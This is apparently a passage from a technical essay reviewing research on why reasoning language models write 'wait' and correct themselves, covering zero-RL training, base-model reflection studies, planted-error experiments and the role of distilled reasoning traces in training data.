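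Ring-Zero is the largest test of that idea so far. Tang and colleagues, mainly at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, Ant Group's trillion-parameter base model. The first stage resembles R1-Zero's training. After 3,600 steps the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME. Tang and colleagues report that it spontaneously developed several reasoning behaviours, including self-verification. They had needed a specially designed reward to encourage self-verification in the 104-billion-parameter model from the same family, but not in this one.

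This contrast is the paper's best evidence that scale matters. It less clearly favours creation over selection, because a larger base model might already have checked its work more often before training. The main text doesn't report a marker rate for either base model, or how often either one verified a step before or after training.

Tang and colleagues instead give an example in which the model correctly finds the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank. It compares its result with a standard formula, writes "Wait", rechecks an integral, finds it correct and concludes that all its methods agree. This is real checking, but as in the "aha moment" trace, there is no visible mistake. The later stages of training make such examples harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on the first-stage model's own solutions, trimmed partly to remove repetitive verification,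 and then ran two more stages of reinforcement learning. The finished model's checking therefore reflects some editing as well as the reward.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the model's more human-sounding phrases, such as "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here" in one trace, come from internet forums and other records of people thinking in the training data. On their account, the model may have learned the words from pretraining and the checking from reinforcement learning. That is possible, but someone who admits to a brain fart in a forum post usually goes on to fix the mistake, so the model could have learned both from the same text.

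Tang and colleagues also measured how many problems the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. This figure rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They interpret the first phase as discovery and the second as "sharpening" what the model can already do. But the early rise doesn't require a new ability. If a model finds a particular solution once in 100,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of finding it in 1,024. If that rate rises to one in 1,000, the chance becomes 64%. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking "dormant" abilities, and say that reinforcement learning can't invent techniques that were missing from pretraining.

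A lot depends on what Ling-2.5-1T-Base was trained on, and the public record is incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, lists the pretraining datasets as undisclosed. According to the Hugging Face model card, *Ling-2.5-1T*, Ant Group upgraded the earlier Ling 2.0 by changing its architecture and training it on another 9 trillion tokens, for a total of 29 trillion.

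Ling 2.0 was trained on reasoning text before any reinforcement learning. According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the model's developers added chain-of-thought data, text that works through a problem step by step, during a 600-billion-token phase of mid-training. They said this was meant to "pre-activate" the model's reasoning ability and give later reinforcement learning a better foundation.

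It isn't certain that Ling-2.5-1T-Base went through this phase, because the card doesn't specify which Ling 2.0 checkpoint the upgrade started from. A checkpoint from the end of mid-training would already have had the chain-of-thought data. The developers could also have started from an earlier one and added such data afterwards, as they did with two smaller models that received a similar change of architecture (*Every Attention Matters*, 2025). Either way, I think the base model for Ring-Zero had probably seen a good deal of step-by-step reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' description of a base that "lacks initial reasoning capabilities". The reasoning text may not have contained "wait", though, since a chain of thought can be a solution with no second thoughts.

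The argument that R1-Zero didn't copy the pattern doesn't work here, because Ant Group released Ling 2.5 in February 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek published R1, and by then traces full of "wait" were widely available online. Measuring the base model's marker rate would be a simple first step. By the rule of three, finding no "wait" in 60,000 sampled tokens would be enough to put the rate below the marker-free threshold.

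## Do models correct themselves before any reinforcement learning?

Some base models correct themselves before any reinforcement learning, though rarely and often badly. In early 2025, several groups reported "aha moments" in small-scale copies of R1-Zero's training. Zeng, Huang and colleagues saw one in Qwen2.5-Math-7B "after just a few training steps", which is very fast for a model to learn a new skill. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same base model the example question from that project without any further training, and it already corrected itself.

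By then, the researchers had sampled base models from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Microsoft's Rho-Math and Meta's Llama 3. Each model answered 500 questions from the MATH training set eight times at each of ten temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0, giving 40,000 responses per model. Because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it, the researchers tried two prompts on each model and kept the one it followed better. One was R1-Zero's prompt, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer.

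Liu and colleagues found reflective phrases in every model family they tested except Llama 3. The phrases were more common at higher temperatures, and the Qwen2.5 models produced the most. Qwen2.5 models wrote "rethink", "recheck" and "try again", while DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". The researchers suspect that these differences come from the pretraining data. They left "wait" off their list of phrases because base models often ramble and the word may not signal reflection. That makes sense for a study of rechecking, but it means the study didn't count "wait".

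Their main measure was the number of questions with reflection in at least one of eight responses, which can make a rare behavior look common. If 1% of responses contain a reflective phrase, the measure would count about 7.7% of questions (1 − 0.99⁸), or about 39 of the 500.

### Superficial self-reflection

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconsidered its answer, it either confirmed a right one, fixed a wrong one, changed a right one to a wrong one, or kept reconsidering without reaching a valid answer. Liu and colleagues call the last two "superficial self-reflection". In one of their examples, the model backtracks without correcting itself. It correctly finds x = 12, then rechecks its work and changes the answer to x = 4.

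In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflective phrases appeared in responses with wrong answers. The model's low accuracy weakens this as evidence against reflection. In the team's later tests, it got 33% of MATH-500 right with the boxed-answer prompt. At that accuracy, about two thirds of the phrases would appear in wrong responses even if they were distributed at random.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, saw it during zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B. In what the team named the "Oops Moment", the model gets the right result, then reflects needlessly and changes it.

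### Longer answers without new reflection

Other groups had treated a sudden growth in response length as a sign that reflection had emerged. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

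Responses got shorter until step 88 and then much longer. The researchers attribute the drop to the 0.1 reward, which the model could earn just by finishing in time and formatting its answer. To earn more after that, it had to try more combinations, which takes more words. The base model already retried in this way, but many of its retries did not help. On this account, training made the retries more frequent and more effective, and the reward scheme caused the jump in length.

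They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 mathematics problems. Response length fell for about 1,700 updates and then rose, but the number of reflective phrases did not rise and fall with it. The run was still at an early stage when they published, so this result is preliminary.

Their longer follow-up, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), identifies another reason why solutions get longer. The published GRPO formula divides each solution's contribution by its number of tokens. The wrong solution in the earlier example, with an advantage of −0.58, would get about −0.0012 per token if it were 500 tokens long, but only −0.00012 if it were 5,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong solution less than each token of a short one. Among right solutions, the same division favours short ones. A "wait" in a long solution thus gets less credit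 when the answer is right and less blame when it is wrong. The researchers removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, and found that wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

### DeepSeek-V3-Base

The pilot study had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. For the follow-up, Liu and colleagues ran that model themselves on 500 MATH questions, using R1-Zero's prompt. They report "a decent amount" of self-reflection and give three examples.

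In one, the model is answering a question about Pascal's triangle when it writes "awkward silence" as a stage direction, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In another, it finds that an equation has no valid solution and proposes checking whether it has made an error. In the third, it writes "Aha!" when it spots a trigonometric identity, though there is no visible error before that point.

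The Pascal's triangle example matters most here because it shows that R1-Zero's base model could write "wait" and change course before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not have to introduce the word. The stage direction also suggests that the model was drawing on informal writing. But one example can't show how often this happened, and neither can the team's count, which again excludes "wait".

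That count combined a search for fifteen phrases, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", with a check by GPT-4o-mini, because each method makes mistakes. A phrase search flags a solution that tries successive values of k and says to "check again" each time. GPT-4o-mini flagged a solution that rejected 496 because it isn't a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492, which is ordinary trial and error. None of the three printed excerpts from DeepSeek-V3-Base contains a phrase from the list. The choice of phrases also matters for other models. In the follow-up, Llama models often wrote "think again", although the pilot had found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B.

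The follow-up also gives a better measure of how much longer R1-Zero's solutions became. The average correct response grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, more than the five- to sevenfold rise in DeepSeek's count of reflective words. The figures come from different sets of responses, but they suggest that the combined rate of those words per character may not have risen, even if the rate of "wait" did.

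Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when it reflected. They took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate, which is about what we would expect if reflection were unrelated to accuracy. Comparing responses to the same question controls for its difficulty, but a model may also reflect more when an attempt is going badly. In that case, reflection could help and still appear mostly in weaker attempts.

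### Planting errors in the reasoning

These studies sampled what base models write on their own. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025), from Essential AI, tests whether a base model can recover from a mistake already in the text it is continuing, and how that ability changes during pretraining.

The researchers adapted six sets of problems. GSM8K and its cleaned-up version, GSM8K-Platinum, contain school-level word problems. In two tasks from CruxEval, the model is given a short Python function and must provide either its output or a suitable input. BIG-Bench Hard mixes logic, language and mathematics puzzles, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

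For the word problems, DeepSeek-V3 turned each correct solution into a small program, changed it in one of seven ways, such as altering a starting quantity, inserting a needless step or omitting the final step, and turned it back into prose. After discarding versions that still gave the original answer, the researchers had 9,070 flawed solutions for GSM8K alone. For the code tasks, GPT-4o wrote plausible reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The TriviaQA version supplied a related passage that didn't contain the answer, so it tested whether a model could resist a misleading source more than whether it could correct a faulty step.

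The prompt contained the question, the flawed reasoning and then the word "Wait," and the model continued from there. In one problem, Mark buys a 400-dollar radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic 50 dollars an hour for three hours. The planted solution works out both costs but leaves the mechanic out of the total, giving 80 dollars. A 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 353 billion tokens, less than a tenth of its eventual pretraining, continued, "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" It then added the missing 150 dollars and reached the correct total of 230.

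That model was one of 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had been trained on 38 billion to about 6 trillion tokens. All came from the first stage of training, before mid-training, and Shah and colleagues describe the data as "organic" web text, so the checkpoints are useful evidence about ordinary text. Shah and colleagues also tested finished Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better.

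A second version of the experiment used the model's own wrong answers instead of planted ones. To compare checkpoints fairly, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, which made the test hard.

They scored reflection in two ways:

- **Explicit reflection** means that the model writes something that recognises and addresses the mistake, whether or not its final answer is right. DeepSeek-V3 did the labelling. Against human labels on three of the tasks, its precision was 95% to 100%, but it found only 61% to 76% of the cases.
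- **Implicit reflection** means that the final answer is right but the model never mentions an error. This category is very broad, because a model that ignores the flawed solution and works out the problem afresh also counts.

Of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, 231 produced at least one success with planted errors, and 154 did with the models' own errors. But one success is little to require from a set of thousands of word problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, where some questions have only two options, a model could get it by guessing.

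The growth with training is more informative. The researchers estimated pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × tokens and correlated its logarithm with the results for each task:

| Correlation with log of pretraining compute | Planted errors | Model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| Rate of explicit reflection | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.88 |

With more pretraining, the models objected more often to both planted errors and their own, and they got better at recovering from the planted ones. Their ability to fix their own errors improved much less consistently. On word problems they had got wrong, pretraining compute had a correlation of 0.75 with explicit reflection but only about 0.3 with accuracy.

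An important gap in the design is that all the supplied reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A model that produced an objection every time after "Wait," would score well on explicit reflection, and there are no correct solutions to test for false alarms. Some of the objections are poor. One model had calculated that two mixed drinks contained 14.67 litres of water. After "Wait," it wrote that 14.67 is not a whole number and suggested rounding up to 15. The right answer is 15, but the mistake was subtracting a whole litre of water for a litre of spilled drink that was only two thirds water. The scoring for word problems checks the last number in the response, so it can't distinguish a lucky objection from a sound one.

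### What does adding "Wait," do?

Shah and colleagues compared three endings to the flawed solutions in GSM8K-Platinum: no added text, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with nothing added, the models recovered more often as pretraining went on. "Wait," improved accuracy further, and the outright admission improved it most. The researchers found that accuracy after "Wait," fitted a simple mixture:

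accuracy after "Wait," = e × M + (1 − e) × S

Here e is the share of responses to "Wait," that explicitly reflect, M is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and S is the rate at which the model reaches the right answer without explicit reflection when nothing is added. If e is 40%, M is 50% and S is 10%, accuracy after "Wait," should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. When the model responds to "Wait," by explicitly reflecting, it does about as well as if someone had told it there was a mistake. Otherwise, the word has almost no effect. The benefit of adding "Wait," rises with pretraining because e does.

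In a further test, the researchers measured the probabilities a model assigned to the right and wrong final answers after a flawed solution. The wrong answer, which agreed with the flawed reasoning, was generally more probable. The gap narrowed during pretraining and almost closed for some 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but the right answer never became the more probable one. This suggests that models need the hint because they otherwise tend to stay consistent with the reasoning already written. Adding "Wait," makes a change of direction more likely.

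Models can show the same weakness after fine-tuning. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that they often fix an error when it comes from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and appending "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could correct these errors but rarely wrote such words themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* links the weakness to fine-tuning data that contains few corrections.

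### Elicited and spontaneous reflection

A model can learn from forum posts and dialogue that an objection or a change of mind often follows "wait", and still be unlikely to write the word itself. Whether it writes "wait" in the middle of a mathematics solution depends on how often people do so in similar text. The word almost never appears in textbooks and published solutions, because the writers remove their false starts.

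OLMo-2's checkpoints often responded to a supplied "Wait," with an objection, but the finished 7-billion-parameter base model rarely wrote the word itself. Kou and colleagues found it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, or once in about 6,250. Some of those uses may not have been reflective. If the reflective share were the same as in Olmo 3 after pretraining (2 of 27), OLMo-2 would write a reflective "wait" about once in 84,000 tokens.

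For Qwen2.5, the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues found it the most reflective family, and *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also reports unprompted self-reflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, though far less than in a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Yet Kou and colleagues found fewer than 0.01 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in every Qwen2.5 base model they tested. The methods differ as follows:

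| | Liu and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 from the MATH training set | MATH-500 |
| Prompt for Qwen2.5 | Step-by-step reasoning, boxed answer | Mostly the boxed-answer prompt from each training recipe |
| Temperature for base models | 0.1 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Words counted | "recheck", "rethink" and similar, but not "wait" | "wait" |
| Unit | Questions with at least one reflective response in eight | Occurrences per 1,000 tokens |

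Temperature can't explain much, because both teams sampled at 1.0. Liu and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which should have made unusual words rarer in their results. Prompts probably aren't the main cause either, because both teams mostly gave Qwen2.5 the kind that asks for a boxed answer. They are still a more plausible cause than temperature, since base models can be very sensitive to them. In the follow-up, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 with no template, 50.6% with the boxed-answer prompt and none of it with R1-Zero's prompt.

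Differences between the two studies' word lists explain most of the conflict. A Qwen2.5 model that writes "let's recheck" counts as reflective in one study but has no marker in the other. The studies also use different units, since Liu and colleagues count questions and Kou and colleagues count markers per 1,000 tokens. If a phrase appeared once in every 100 responses of 400 tokens each, it would turn up on about 39 of 500 questions, enough for Liu and colleagues to say that the model reflects. Its rate would be only 0.025 per 1,000 tokens, half the 0.05 threshold below which Kou and colleagues call a base model marker-free.

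Qwen2.5 could recheck its work before reinforcement learning, but it seldom used the word "wait" when it did. This rechecking may not come from ordinary web text. Qwen2.5 models answered every question without any template, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined to answers. They note that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included data from chat models. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without a template, so its "Wait, I'm overthinking" is better evidence that the pattern comes from ordinary text.

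Kou and colleagues also supplied the word to Qwen2.5-32B, which had never written it in their sample. They inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step. Their judging model reported a revision 36.2 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next," but the size of this effect is unreliable because the judge found only 27% of the real revisions in a check against human labels. A separate automatic test found no difference, but it failed its own accuracy check, so the researchers call the experiment inconclusive. If the effect is real, the word can prompt Qwen2.5-32B to revise even when nothing is wrong, which is different from noticing a mistake.

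The experiments that supply "Wait," to the model suggest that the word can help substantially, at least when the preceding step is wrong. For reinforcement learning, how often a model writes the word unprompted also matters. In the two-option model from earlier, "wait" would take about 30 times as long to become common in a base model that writes it 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens as in one that writes it five times per 1,000, even if both gained equally from it.

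## Which training data supplies the word?

Many base models can object to a mistake once someone has written "Wait," for them, but few write the word on their own while solving a problem. People use "wait" this way online, so a model could have learned it from web text. In models with a public training history, though, the word becomes common only later, when developers add reasoning traces. Other models wrote most of those traces, so we also have to ask where the first of those models learned it.

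### Human sources of the phrase

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the pattern in the kind of text that models train on. They first asked Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, for web pages where someone checks an answer or solves a problem in several ways. One page describes a student who rushes through x + 7 = 10 and writes x = 2. Substituting 2 gives 9 = 10, so the student has to look for another solution. This is self-correction, but a teacher describes it from outside, and nobody in the passage says "wait".

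The researchers then searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used in pretraining. They used an algorithm called MinHash to find text similar to 31 phrases generated by GPT-4o. Three of the phrases begin with "Wait", such as "Wait, does that check out?" Others, such as "Let's think step by step", don't express second thoughts. Many of the matches came from discussion forums, where people suggest approaches, question one another and fix mistakes. Yeo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces may have originated in human dialogue. They also note that forums are a common source of text in OpenWebMath, so forum matches were likely in any case.

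The forum excerpts in the paper come from a statistics software forum, a physics forum and Stack Exchange. Most of the matching phrases, such as "Is this correct?" and "Am I missing something?", ask another person for help. The excerpt closest to the "but wait" pattern is a comment on a puzzle about drug tests. The writer asks whether a single test of one unit would satisfy the rules, then adds, "Ah, I guess you have to perform exactly 25 tests." The writer changes their mind within one message but signals it with "Ah", and none of the excerpts contains "wait".

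The search by Yeo and colleagues shows that people doubt and correct themselves in mathematical text online. It produced examples instead of counts, so we don't know how often people say "wait" when they do this. Even with a count, we wouldn't know which documents a model had learned the word from. To find out, researchers would have to train a second model without the candidate documents, or estimate how much each one affected the output.

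Forum threads could still teach a model to follow a wrong step with an objection, even if no single author in them does both. One user posts a wrong step, the next replies "wait, shouldn't that be a minus?", and the model trains on the whole thread as one text. This may be why OLMo-2's checkpoints so often responded to a supplied "Wait," with an objection.

Filtering may make such exchanges rarer in the training data. Olmo 3's developers scored web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text came partly from chatbot conversations and from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the developers could then include the best-scoring pages up to seven times. A polished explanation is less likely to contain a false start than a student's first attempt at a problem.

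### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Kou and colleagues sampled solutions from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at five points before any reinforcement learning:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 141,000 | 0.0% | 0.04 |
| Pretraining, step 707,000 | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| Pretraining, step 1.41 million | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
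| Released base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |

The model wrote "wait" at the same rate at the third checkpoint as at the first, after ten times as many training steps. If it had been slowly learning the word from ordinary text, the rate should have risen between them. Instead, the rate rose about a hundredfold during mid-training, which used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining.

The pretraining checkpoints' low rate of "wait" is harder to interpret because they solved almost none of the problems, and a model that can't write a coherent solution has little occasion to reconsider one. But mathematical ability alone doesn't make a model write "wait". Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base solved 79.2% of MATH-500 in one of the survey's tests without using the word once. Olmo 3 probably needed both the ability to write a solution and training text with examples of where to use "wait".

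The model doesn't always use "wait" to reconsider. Annotators judged only 15 of 27 uses after mid-training to be reflective. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 35% to 75%. But even at 35%, the model would write a reflective "wait" 1.4 times per 1,000 tokens, about 35 times its pretraining rate for the word in any sense, so the main result holds despite the small sample.

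The timing fits the arrival of reasoning traces, which made up about 8% of the mid-training mixture. The two largest sources were traces by QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, and a general reasoning mix, at 1.87 billion tokens each. Two existing collections, Llama Nemotron and OpenThoughts2, provided 1.25 billion tokens each, and Gemini traces provided 246 million. Another 850 million came from OpenMathReasoning, a collection of mathematics solutions. The developers had GPT-4.1 tidy up these solutions but told it to keep all of the original reasoning and thoughts, so any "wait" in them probably survived.

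Only about a billion tokens of traces were new. To make most of them, the developers took existing mathematics and programming problems and added notes on common pitfalls, ways to verify an answer and the like. They then prompted GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write traces that exercised particular skills. For the rest, a program generated problems whose answers another program could check, the same two models solved them, and the developers kept the correct traces. Ettinger and colleagues write that they included traces partly to prepare the base model for its reasoning and zero-RL versions. If the traces did put "wait" into the base model, that effect was roughly what the developers intended.

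The next stage of training fits this explanation too. To help Olmo 3 handle longer documents, the developers trained it on another 50 billion tokens, about two thirds of which came from the mid-training mixture. If they sampled that mixture evenly, this stage included another 2.7 billion tokens of traces. The rate of "wait" rose from 4.03 to 4.94 during the stage.

However, mid-training added other new text besides the traces. It included nearly 900 million tokens of computer-generated conversations about mathematics solutions, which may well contain the word "wait". Another 5 billion tokens came from scientific and educational web pages that the developers collected between September 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's first examples of o1's traces and then DeepSeek-R1's traces became public during those months, so some pages may have quoted them. Human forum posts are a less likely source, because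 Reddit threads entered the mixture only after GPT-4o-mini had turned them into multiple-choice questions, which would have removed most of the back-and-forth.

To isolate the effect of the traces, researchers would need to count "wait" in the output of a model trained without them. Ettinger and colleagues trained on an earlier version of the mixture with and without the traces and instruction data, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. Leaving both out lowered the average benchmark score from 50.7 to 48.8 and the mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1. They don't report a count of "wait" for these runs. A count would be very informative, but it couldn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the instruction data, because they removed the two together.

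Their experiments that used less compute would be better for answering this question. To judge a single source, they usually trained a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a run on web text alone. In one smaller test of this kind, adding the new reasoning data raised accuracy on GSM8K from 18.4% to 26.8%. Counting "wait" in the model's output after each run would show which sources supply the word, and whether the computer-generated conversations can supply it without any reasoning traces.

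### Other base models that write "wait"

Kou and colleagues found that two other base models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base, also write the word often, at rates similar to Olmo 3's. Both companies included reasoning data in their training mixtures.

| Base models | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Relevant training data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, all sizes tested | below 0.01 | Questions joined to answers, Liu and colleagues suspect |
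| Qwen3, 4B to 30B | 0 to 0.03 | A pretraining stage with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.16 | Mid-training that focused on mathematics |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 9B | 0.93 to 1.96 | Not established |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.18 | Includes reasoning data |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.94 | Includes reasoning traces, about 8% of mid-training |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 | Includes reasoning data |

Prompts and settings affect the rate, so small differences between rows mean little. But a difference in prompts is unlikely to explain a gap between almost zero and four or five per 1,000 tokens. Three developers reported adding reasoning data before the base model was finished, and all three base models write "wait" about as often as a finished reasoning model.

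Qwen3 shows that the type of reasoning data matters. Alibaba raised the share of reasoning text in one stage of pretraining, yet the base models rarely write "wait". Kou and colleagues say it is unclear whether that text included reasoning traces. If it consisted of clean solutions, in which each step follows from the last, a model could have learned to reason from it without seeing anyone change their mind.

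The base models changed between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. All four Qwen3.5 base models write "wait", and the smallest does so about twice as often as the largest. Alibaba may have added reasoning traces on purpose, or it may have collected web pages late enough to include traces that people had posted from other models. The frequency of "wait" can't distinguish between the two. For recent models, ordinary web text is a poor stand-in for human writing, because a "wait" in a 2026 forum post may be quoted from a chatbot.

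### Fine-tuning on traces

In a controlled fine-tuning experiment, Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", and fine-tuned copies of it on 512 short, correct traces. One set of traces had sentences that opened with "Wait,", and a matching set had the word deleted. After fine-tuning, the first model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens and the second 0.03 times. With only 64 traces containing the word, the rate still reached 1.60. Because the matching sets differed only in that word, its presence in the traces must have caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned model had learned when to reconsider a step, since a model could reach the same rate by scattering "Wait," at the start of sentences.

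Released models show a similar effect. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces, starting from models without the marker, 13 went on to write "wait" at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The median for the group was 3.54. Some of them, including QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B, also went through reinforcement learning afterwards, which could have changed the rate. These five had only the fine-tuning:

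| Model | Starting model | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | below 0.01 | 3.25 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 3.19 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4 | 0 | 1.56 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | below 0.01 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model write "wait" less often. It lowered MiMo-7B's rate from 4.95 to 3.77 times per 1,000 tokens. Olmo 3's rate fell only slightly, from 5.1 to 4.8. OLMo-2 7B's rate fell from 0.16 to zero when its developers fine-tuned it as an ordinary chat model. We would expect these changes if a model moves towards the rate in the text it is trained to imitate.

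Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compared a student model directly with its teacher. They collected one DeepSeek-R1 solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions, with five passes over the set. R1 had got 85.4% of the problems right, and they kept the wrong solutions, so about 134 of the traces led to a wrong answer.

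They counted words in solutions to the 2024 AIME by the student, R1, the original Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO-32B, a zero-RL model built on the same base. The student often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 did. These words were rare or almost absent from the base model and DAPO-32B solutions, which worked through numbered steps in a more formal style. The two trained models used words such as "define" and "denote" about equally often.

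The student's solutions were also longer, averaging about 14,000 tokens compared with 7,900 for DAPO-32B. The extra length would nearly double a raw count of any word, but it can't turn a word that a model almost never uses into a frequent one. The student was also more accurate, scoring 61.2% on the 2024 AIME against 50.6% for DAPO-32B. But it had copied R1's mathematics as well as its use of "wait", so the higher score isn't evidence that "wait" helped.

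Hu and colleagues got this result with only 920 traces. If those were as long as the student's own solutions, they came to about 13 million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the traces in Olmo 3's mid-training. *Through the Valley* (2025) also reports that the share of reflective responses from Qwen models rose sharply after fine-tuning on as few as 8,000 long traces. The researchers checked this with both a list of key phrases and GPT-4o-mini. They describe reflection as a surface feature that models pick up quickly. In two small Qwen2.5 models, the reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

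*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 samples from R1 was enough to bring it close to OpenAI's o1-preview on a range of mathematics and coding tasks. The structure of the traces mattered more than the content of the individual steps, which helps explain why "wait" spreads so easily. Markers like it are part of the structure, and the same few recur in traces on every subject, whereas the mathematics in each trace is mostly specific to its problem.

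#### A model that copied different words

NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B is the only model below the cut-off. Its developers fine-tuned it on responses from R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1. It writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's choice of marker depends on the traces it was trained on. By their threshold for base models, 0.05 per 1,000, Nemotron would also count as writing "wait", which would make the tally 14 out of 14.

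Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on R1-0528 using "but" and "perhaps" similarly often. Counting those words in the traces that NVIDIA used would test this. The numbers also need a closer look, because starting a sentence with "but" every ten tokens or so is far from normal prose, and some of the output may be repetitive.

Models also differ in how they punctuate the word. In both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, nearly nine in ten uses are "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also puts the word at the start of a sentence, but uses that exact form at most 10% of the time. If all three models had learned the word from similar web text, we might expect them to punctuate it similarly. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained gpt-oss-120b, and reinforcement learning can make a model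 use the comma less often.

### Where did the first traces get the word?

Training on a teacher model's traces explains why a student model writes "wait", but not why the teacher does. For DeepSeek-R1, part of the explanation is that people edited its training traces. R1's first fine-tuning used thousands of examples with what *DeepSeek-R1* calls a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process". People rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a conversational first person, and a language model then imitated their rewrites to produce more examples. The developers attribute R1's vivid style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

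R1-Zero was already writing "wait" often by the end of its training, so the editors didn't have to introduce the word. But rewriting a formal solution to sound like a person thinking aloud would probably add a few more. The next stage of training may also have encouraged the word, because it rewarded R1 for the share of words in the target language. In an English solution, "wait" would have received a slightly higher reward than the same remark in Chinese. To find out how much the editing contributed, researchers would need to compare the marker rate in R1-Zero's original traces with the rate in the rewritten ones.

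Less is public about QwQ, which wrote a large part of Olmo 3's traces. Alibaba's Qwen team has said that it started QwQ-32B from a "cold-start checkpoint" and then used outcome-based rewards, so some training came before the reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, hardly ever writes "wait", while the finished model writes it 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens. Zero-RL models from the same base hardly write it either, so the cold-start data are the most likely source. Those data are not public, and we don't know whether people or models wrote them. R1 can't be the source for the whole QwQ family, since Alibaba released a preview of QwQ in 2024, before R1 came out.

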